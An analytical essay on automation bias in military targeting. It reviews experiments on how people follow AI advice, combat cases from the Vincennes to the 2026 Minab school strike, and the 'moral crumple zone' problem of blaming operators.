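Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. They analysed accuracy only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden in the harder rounds and nobody could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these easier rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

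Both figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates still include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. If each group was right as often in the easier rounds before seeing the advice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about one right answer in nine and the public about one in three.

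Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. The measure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice, so these figures may not show widespread algorithm aversion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI advice came up in about four rounds of every nine, which would make 524 rounds. The reported total is 516, so it evidently covers every easier round with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so rejections in 44.4% of the total mean that cadets "rejected" correct advice around nine times in ten. Since cadets were usually right to begin with, most of these rejections must have been cases in which they kept a right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

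The difference in following wrong advice is better supported. It remained after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the matched public hardly responded to that information. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, but they did not test that explanation. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The harder rounds left out of the analysis may matter most for a weapon that defers, because a contact that nobody can identify from the picture is the kind its software would refer to an operator.

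### Deciding whether to kill

People deferred to the machine's advice far more often in two experiments that framed the task as a drone war. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports both experiments, which involved 135 students and 423 online participants. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They then saw eight aerial photographs in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph returned without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. They had no time limit for these decisions.

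The robot disagreed at random in half of the 12 rounds. When it did, students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and online participants 67.3% of the time. These percentages count only the rounds with a disagreement, so they are not comparable with the 3.9% and 9.0% from the aircraft task. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among students and from 65% to 41% among online participants. Decisions about firing changed about as often as identifications.

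Participants did not follow the robot entirely blindly. In both experiments, the odds of reversing an answer were roughly twice as high when that answer was wrong as when it was right. They were also about 1.6 times as high when participants had first identified an enemy as when they had first identified civilians, so the robot dissuaded people from killing more easily than it persuaded them to kill. Participants who reversed their answers had been less sure of them at first.

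It is also debatable how unreasonable the participants were. When two independent sources disagree, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random, and those in the online experiment rated it as more capable than themselves. Given that belief, changing an uncertain answer made sense. Their mistake was to believe this without any evidence of how well the robot performed. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model how militaries identify targets.

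If operators in the battery gave way to the software this often, they would lose much of the benefit of deferral. Suppose the display shows the software's best guess with each deferred contact. In the band from 0.5 to 1.5, that guess is right 62% of the time. If an operator who relies on independent evidence is right 84% of the time, the two disagree on 42% of cases. The table assumes that the operator is equally likely to give way whether the software is right or wrong.

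| Disagreements in which the operator gives way | Right guesses followed | Wrong guesses followed | Operator's errors per hour (14.5 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 86% | 24% | 2.6 |
| 58% (as the students did) | 93% | 65% | 4.2 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 5.5 |

An operator who gave way to the software as often as the students did would make almost twice as many errors as one who never gave way, and would lose more than half of their advantage over the software. If the software were right on 92% of these cases, giving way would reduce errors. But the uncertain cases that software defers are the ones on which its advice is worst.

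### Following right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, directly compared how often people follow right and wrong advice, using a task unrelated to weapons. Participants attempted seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. They could consult a chatbot on each puzzle, but the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants opened the chatbot on about half of the puzzles, and the percentages below cover only those. Each d′ value is calculated from the two percentages in its row.

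| Conditions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Study 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Study 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Study 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Study 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

In Study 2, participants followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, which nearly meets the test for reflexive approval. But many people would have reached the same wrong answer alone, so the cases counted as following wrong advice include some in which the chatbot made no difference. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. In Study 1, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, whether or not they opened it.

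People did better when they had a reason to check. In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but still followed it more often than not. They also followed right advice slightly more often than the others did, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. The same people received both the reward and the feedback, so it is unclear which helped.

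Asking operators is unlikely to establish whether they approve by reflex. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, reports that no participant advised by a robot described following it blindly. But people may not know how much the advice affected them. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants who had the chatbot were more confident on average than those who did not (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

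### Whether time pressure makes it worse

Experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers measure different things. A hurried person may use a machine more, follow its wrong advice more often, or become worse at telling whether its advice is right. Using it more can be sensible, because someone who has only glimpsed a contact has less evidence to weigh against the machine's.

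The clearest evidence that people rely more on automation under time pressure comes from *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). In the experiment, 129 people saw two photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system and answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The system improved accuracy most when participants had seen the photographs for only two seconds. Its wrong decisions lowered accuracy at every time limit.

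Even with the system's help, participants were less accurate on average than the system alone. Approving every decision by reflex would therefore have raised their average score, but nobody would have caught the system's errors. There is little evidence on those errors, because the system made only two in each block of 26 pairs. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier photographs, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant.

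Two studies with military tasks also found that people used automation more when hurried. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in simulated drone images depended more on an automated aid when they had less time, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. When Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions, participants under time pressure used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, people switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a hidden feature, so either could be the reason.

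Shaw and Nave found no such increase in their second study, which had 485 participants. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). They followed right advice less often with the limit, perhaps partly because some ran out of time. The d′ values in the table suggest that hurried participants lost the little ability they had to tell right advice from wrong, but that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

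The most useful test for expert work comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the images each time. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI overall and made their estimates less accurate when wrong advice misled them.

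That result shows how studies can reach different findings about time pressure without contradicting each other. An estimate can move part of the way towards bad advice, so greater reliance can make each error larger without producing more errors. An operator who must approve or refuse an attack cannot partly follow the advice, so the same increase in reliance would either leave the decision unchanged or reverse it. A mistaken attack would do the same harm however narrowly the operator had been persuaded. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found less reliance on automation in time-critical tasks, and suggest that the effect depends on the task and setting.

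The evidence suggests that people rely somewhat more on advice when hurried, but it doesn't establish that they generally follow wrong advice more often. For the battery, this bias is probably less dangerous than having no time to call the air traffic controller, because an operator who has only the software's score will tend to agree with it anyway.

### From advice to deferral

Almost all of these experiments offered participants advice on easy and hard cases alike. A weapon that defers selectively may instead send its doubtful cases to the operator without a recommendation. The operator then cannot make a commission error, the form of automation bias in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Shaw and Nave's second study gives some support for this. Without a time limit, participants who opened the chatbot at most once solved about half of the puzzles, with no reliable difference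 between those it would have answered correctly and those it would have answered wrongly. Participants who opened it more often solved 80% when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. However, participants chose how often to open the chatbot, and the frequent users already trusted AI more.

Operators could still approve by reflex when the system gives no recommendation. The battery in the opening case displays a 60% probability that the aircraft is hostile, and an operator could treat that as mild advice to attack. The wording "Approve attack?" also suggests an answer, unlike "Identify this contact". None of these experiments compared such prompts. Comparing the two approval rates would still test for reflexive approval, whatever the screen shows.

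The experiments also don't test errors of omission properly. Kahn and colleagues point out that people in the aircraft task could change an answer only after receiving advice, so nobody could fail to act because an alert was missing. With selective deferral, an operator may assume that any contact the software handles alone is safe to ignore. The clinicians in the previous section who missed more treatments when the AI deferred may have made a related mistake, but they had received a message about the case.

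The rate of wrong advice was also unrealistically high, at around half in the aircraft, drone-war and puzzle experiments. No military would knowingly field a system that was wrong so often. People who use a reliable system have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to see it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The drone-war experiments could therefore understate how often operators would follow a good system's rare mistakes. But their participants were untrained and had only a fleeting memory to rely on, which would make them defer to the advice more than a professional with two minutes and a telephone. In the pathology study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

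The tasks were also too short for participants to tire or to settle into a routine, as they might over weeks of uneventful shifts. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, and the drone-war participants made 12 decisions. The experiments show that people often accept wrong advice, but none varied how many cases the machine passed to the person. They therefore don't show whether an operator who receives 24 deferrals an hour approves more of them by reflex than one who receives six. Testing this would require trained operators to work full shifts at several deferral thresholds, with and without the software's best guess on the screen, and with enough protected contacts among the cases to compare the two approval rates.

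## What cases from combat show

Unlike those experiments, combat involves trained operators, working weapons and real consequences. But nobody controls the conditions, and investigators have to reconstruct what the operators knew from recordings and memory. They usually investigate because something has gone badly wrong. Of the five best-known cases, three concern air-defence crews who had minutes or seconds to decide, and two concern officers who approved targets from lists that software had helped to prepare.

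### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. This is the best documented of the five cases because the ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar measurements and many of the crew's button presses. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

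Aegis gave the crew the aircraft's position, course, speed, altitude and transponder code. It did not identify the type of aircraft or recommend an attack. The crew labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders required that label for every aircraft that took off from Iran. The ship would fire only if the captain, Will Rogers, turned a key, so this was management by consent, with holding fire as the default.

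| Time before the captain turned the key | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Aircraft 87 km away at 900 feet, sending a civil code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| About 4 minutes | 63 km away at 6,200 feet, civil code only | Announced an F-14 fighter after one operator saw a military code |
| About 3 minutes | 54 km away at 7,000 feet | Asked permission to fire at 37 km; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
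| Just over 1 minute | 37 km away at about 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the radio warnings |
| Last 20 to 30 seconds | Above 11,000 feet and still climbing, at about 380 knots | Reported that it was descending and speeding up |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds the console stayed set to receive replies from the area around the airfield, which the military also used. Aegis itself never linked a military code to the airliner.

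Overload is easy to see in this case. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of the threat to deciding to fire. That is longer than the two minutes the battery's operator needs on average, but Rogers was also directing a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and to keep the other pointing at the boats, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. The general in charge of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The crew also had trouble with the controls. A colleague had not completed the authorisation for a guidance radar, so one operator pressed the request button more than 20 times before the system accepted the request.

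Rogers had assigned an experienced officer to watch the air picture. The officer passed on reports of a descent without checking them, although the officer's console showed the altitude, and later explained that the data had meant little compared with reports from trusted people. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information.

Official accounts disagree about where the false reports came from. The US Department of Defense suggested that a crew member who was convinced the aircraft was an F-14 had unconsciously distorted the data to fit, or had confused the range and altitude figures. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the reports to a reused track number. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the number another US ship was using for it, and 4474 was reassigned to a distant US Navy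 jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew answered, correctly for the jet, that it was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 investigators had ruled out one kind of mix-up between tracks, but their timeline lends this explanation some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then flying at 448 knots, much closer to the speed the crew reported than the airliner's 380 knots.

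Either way, the display made the mistake harder to catch. It did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times (Cummings, 2006, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*). The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude at all.

It is also unclear how much the false reports mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering, but the head of Central Command thought they might have been.

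Aegis gave no advice on the Vincennes, and the people who mattered most did not look at what it showed, so some writers are wrong to cite the case as one of people rejecting correct advice from a machine. The nearest thing to reflexive approval happened between humans, when the regional commander, with no time to verify that the aircraft was an F-14, agreed to the attack on condition that the ship warn it first.

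The Vincennes had permission to fire at 37 km, but Rogers waited for more than a minute after the aircraft passed that point. The crew used the time to send further warnings, which went unanswered, and nobody checked the spoken reports against the consoles. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 30 km away, saw the aircraft climbing and judged that it was no threat, but he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that the cruiser had better information.

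### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings describes the Patriot as a highly complex system managed by exception. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they admitted they lacked training.

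The operator in the running example would complete an examination within ten seconds only 8% of the time, even with no other tasks. A ten-second veto period lets an operator stop an attack that already looks wrong, but rarely leaves enough time to check whether it is wrong.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent the coded query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer and got no reply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to their headquarters and could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile.

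The one-minute and ten-second figures need not conflict, because one may be counted from when the track appeared and the other from when the computer proposed an attack. The two accounts differ more on what the crew had to do. A crew that launches a missile itself is consenting to the attack rather than failing to veto it, so the Tornado case is weaker evidence about veto periods than it first seems. Even with a full minute, the battery's operator would complete only 39% of examinations.

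The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Delay would have helped in this case because the evidence was improving, but the crew could not know that. To them, waiting seemed to mean letting a missile hit the battery.

This case is unusual because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missile attacks. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The board also reported in 2005 that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The British inquiry found that training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

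In the wartime example, most deferred contacts were lawful targets. But over Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly, so an operator who knew this should have demanded very strong evidence before letting an attack go ahead. Training for heavy missile attacks would have taught operators the opposite. The ratio of 4,000 to one still does not show how an operator should have treated a missile symbol, because that depends on how many of the tracks the software labelled as missiles were really aircraft. Neither report's published summary gives that number. The claim that the operators approved by reflex is also only an inference. The crew that fired on the Tornado did query it first, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the software's classification.

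### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, about three minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority published its final report in March 2021.

According to that report, the crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign it, so its display showed directions that were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport therefore looked like an object approaching from somewhere else. The operator took it for a threat and reported it to the coordination centre, received no answer, and fired less than a minute after the unit had detected the aircraft. Under the rules, an operator who could not reach the centre had no authority to fire.

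The official report supports the claim that the operator fired after failing to reach command. But according to the report, the centre's recordings contain no trace of the operator's message, so that part of the account rests on what the unit told investigators. Days after the attack, the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander said that communications were disrupted and that the operator had ten seconds to decide. In the final report's timeline, the operator had several times that long. The operator also fired a second missile about half a minute after the first.

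A Canadian government team published its own analysis in June 2021 and criticised Iran for giving little evidence for its explanation. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and concluded that the operator had probably decided alone. But it could not interview the operator or examine the launcher, and Iran's civil investigators depended on what the military told them.

PS752 shows the danger of an unanswered request better than the other cases, though a person made the request, not a machine. The operator was unsure, or at least obliged to ask, and referred the case up the chain of command. When no answer came, the operator should have held fire by default. In the running example, the system itself applies that default when the window closes. In the Iranian unit it was only a rule, and the operator, who believed a cruise missile was coming, fired anyway. A safe default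 for late answers therefore protects an airliner only if the operator cannot easily override it, or has enough time and calm to follow it.

Neither report shows that the coordination centre had a backlog, and nobody approved the attack, so this case is not evidence of overload or reflexive approval. More time would have helped only if the operator had used it to check a source other than the misaligned display, such as the airport's departures. Other airliners had taken off safely from the same airport that morning.

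### Lavender in Gaza

The claim that officers approved targets in 20 seconds comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The article drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that a review of several hundred names had found about 10% to be wrong. According to the article, officers often checked only whether the target was a man. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, and saw no value in the human role except as a stamp of approval.

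The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own orders.

The Guardian reported the story the same day, but relied on the same six officers, so its article is not independent confirmation. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that the rules required human intelligence to support the system's output, but that the military relaxed this requirement during the war and some soldiers ignored it. This account conflicts with the claim that no further check existed, but makes it more plausible that some officers skipped that check. The public evidence does not show how common 20-second reviews were.

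If the officers' account is right, this is the clearest example of reflexive approval among the five cases. A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man will approve wrongly marked men about as often as militants. As in the wartime example, approving every name would usually have been right, but a 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

The officer's figures suggest that the length of the queue did not make the reviews so short. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. Other duties may have filled the day, and the officers also described pressure from above to produce more targets, but a shortage of time for this one task does not explain the haste. The targets did not force it either, because a name on a list does not require a decision within seconds, as a target approaching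 at 15 km a minute might.

The 20 seconds also cover only one step. The same officers said that other people and programs then had to locate the person and estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. The figure is therefore not the total time humans spent on a strike, but it may be all the time anyone spent checking whether the person was a militant.

### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also ranks possible targets, suggests which unit and weapon to use, and produces new lists once damage reports come in. According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems.

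The published totals show how fast the campaign moved.

| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 42 |
| To 11 March 2026 | About 5,500 | 19 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 14 |

For comparison, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counts more than 85 targets in one night of US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Central Command said it had also identified those targets with Maven's help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the source of the figure for 11 March, also reported 6,000 Israeli strikes on 3,400 targets. Because strikes can outnumber targets, comparing one side's strikes with the other's targets would mislead.

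A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but much of the review was done before the strikes. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports from former officials that Central Command has built up its list of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that people check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 100 reviewers had each spent eight hours on that last check, each of the 1,000 targets would have received 48 minutes, or less than five minutes with ten reviewers. The published accounts do not give the number of reviewers, so we cannot tell from the tempo alone whether the checks were hasty.

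Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions about what to strike. He said in the same statement that AI tools could reduce processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Having a human make the final decision does not ensure careful review, since an officer who approves every target on a list without reading it is also making the final decision.

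### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base, and by 2018 they showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A US analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for planning strikes. Later reviews of the building did not correct that database.

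Officials first blamed human error. In March, they told The New York Times that Central Command's officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Futurism. They thought it unlikely that new technology was responsible, although the military was still examining whether AI had played a part. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, who they said had missed both the changes in the images and public information about the school. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear. According to Klare's summary of the military's preliminary assessment, however, the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, which fits poorly with a target list that people had compiled over decades.

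Later findings again pointed to outdated data, but also to haste and misplaced trust. Officials described these findings from the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg, and other outlets relayed its report. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets, and Maven helped staff do in minutes target-list work that had once taken hours. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and none of their members had reviewed the site.

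None of this shows that AI chose the school. Zee News reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack it. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing suggests its software was at fault. The "over-reliance on AI" in many headlines refers to what staff believed the software would do for them. Lawfare likewise blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets rather than the use of AI in it.

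The Pentagon has not officially confirmed these details. Members of Congress cited by KEYT said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April. In mid-October a Pentagon official told reporters that the investigation was still under way. The Straits Times reported that the defence secretary's advisers wanted to hold the report back until after the November elections. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

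If the reported findings are right, Minab was an error of omission, which the experiments hardly tested. The staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, rather than following a wrong recommendation to attack a school. Selective deferral has the same weakness when the machine is confident and wrong. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. In effect, these flags provide grounds for returning a case to a person, which the software lacked on 28 February.

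More review time would have prevented the strike only if the reviewers had looked beyond the database, which listed the target as a military site. Comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the playground, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Haste may well have discouraged such checks. But the database had been wrong for years before reviewers were rushed, and a slower campaign with the same review practices could have hit the same building.

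### What the records support

| Case | Best-supported facts | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Aegis showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code; the captain had under four minutes and was fighting another battle | Why the crew reported a descent, and whether that decided the outcome |
| Patriot | The software took the Tornado for a missile; the crew had about a minute and poor communications | That the operators approved by reflex |
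| PS752 | The unit fired without authorisation | That the operator tried to reach command, which rests on Iran's account |
| Lavender | The military used a system of that name to help its analysts | How many officers spent only 20 seconds on a name, and how little they checked |
| Minab | US missiles hit a school that US records listed as a military site | That haste and trust in Maven caused reviewers to miss the error |

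None of these is a clean case of selective deferral, in which a system refers only uncertain decisions to a human. The Vincennes and the Iranian unit needed human consent for any attack. The Patriot proposed attacks whenever its rules for classifying a threat were met, not when the classification was uncertain. By the officers' account, Lavender gave reviewers the people it rated most likely to be militants, the opposite of deferring uncertain cases. Maven supplied targets and information to planners who were supposed to approve everything. The cases therefore cannot show how moving a deferral threshold affects an operator's accuracy.

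These cases are also a skewed sample, because governments and journalists investigate disasters, while a correct decision not to fire rarely leaves a public record. The day before the Vincennes fired, another US ship, the USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that seemed threatening. The US Department of Defense's report on the airliner's downing covers that encounter in one sentence. Without a count of such encounters, nobody can work out how often crews under this kind of pressure make the right decision.

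## The moral crumple zone: responsibility without control

After a mistaken attack, investigators can usually name the person who approved it, but they have more trouble naming everyone who decided how many cases that person had to handle, what the screen showed and what would happen when time ran out. The operator may therefore take most of the blame for a result that others did more to cause. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a whole system's failure, despite having had only limited control over that system. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator, and Elish notes that it can happen accidentally or intentionally.

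### Air France Flight 447

One of Elish's cases closely resembles a deferral. In 2009 an Airbus flying from Brazil to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which cannot work without those readings, handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. When the nose was high enough, the computer rejected the sensor data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but each time a pilot did so, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

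The pilots made serious mistakes, and Elish accepts that they should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. But Airbus already knew that sensors of this type could ice up, and this aircraft was still waiting for replacements. The French investigators also listed training and the aircraft's feedback to its crew among the causes, while US news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of this focus on the pilots to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only component that can be said to have failed. A weapon that defers a case to an overloaded operator could likewise count as working correctly.

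Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months looking for the cause. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and it had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. A mistaken attack after a deferral would usually differ in all these respects. The public would hear of a destroyed airliner within hours, the operator would have seen an on-screen warning of doubt, and the software would have worked as intended.

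### How this differs from a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. Kneer and Christen trace the idea to the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). The idea rests on the principle that people are to blame only for what they could sufficiently control. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In Sparrow's view, neither the programmer nor the commander controls such a machine well enough to deserve the blame, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

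In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, people blame one person too much, and others who deserve some of the blame may escape it. But a responsibility gap can lead to a crumple zone. Kneer and Christen discuss the philosopher John Danaher's argument that people want to see somebody punished for serious harm. If they can't find anyone who deserves punishment, they may settle on an undeserving person.

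Deferring doubtful cases to a human closes the responsibility gap only if that human has real control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on robot swarms in crisis response, notes that moral crumple zones arise especially where a required human in the loop only rubber-stamps decisions. Its example is an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means of checking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the blame falls on the nurse who was supposed to catch the error.

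### An approval after eight seconds

Suppose the battery shoots down an airliner. The log records that the screen showed a 60% probability that the aircraft was hostile, and that a named operator approved the attack after eight seconds. In the running example, only about 6% of examinations take eight seconds or less, so the approval looks careless.

The log does not record who chose the deferral threshold, designed the display or set the default, or how many operators the commander put on the shift. Yet these choices largely determined how much time the operator had. At 14.5 deferrals an hour, 22% of cases reach the operator with less than two minutes of the decision window left, or after it has closed. If an engineer widens the deferral band so that the operator receives 24 cases an hour, that share rises to 59%.

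Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for a harm only if the person understood the situation well enough and was able to act differently. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added that the person needs a fair opportunity to use that ability. Operators in very different positions could produce the same eight-second entry.

| Condition | Operator opens the case with four minutes left | Operator opens the case with ten seconds left |
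|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sees the 60% and can telephone the air traffic controller | Sees the 60% and has no time to learn more |
| Ability to do otherwise | Can refuse, or keep examining | Can refuse, or let the window close |
| Fair opportunity | Yes, unless other urgent cases are waiting | No chance to examine the contact |

The operator with four minutes left deserves much of the blame, and so do the officers who claimed to have spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, if they had time for more. The operator with ten seconds left cannot fairly be blamed for failing to telephone, but still chose to attack an unexamined aircraft when the battery would have held fire if the operator had done nothing. That choice is easier to excuse if superiors had punished earlier refusals, or had said that a missed bomber would kill everyone on the base. If the default were to attack, the operator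 could not have prevented the attack by doing nothing.

Superiors may also have tolerated the habit for a long time. In the wartime example, an operator who approves everything in eight seconds makes about 116 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and about 110 of them are right. A commander who saw the eight-second approvals in the log every day and did not object helped make them normal.

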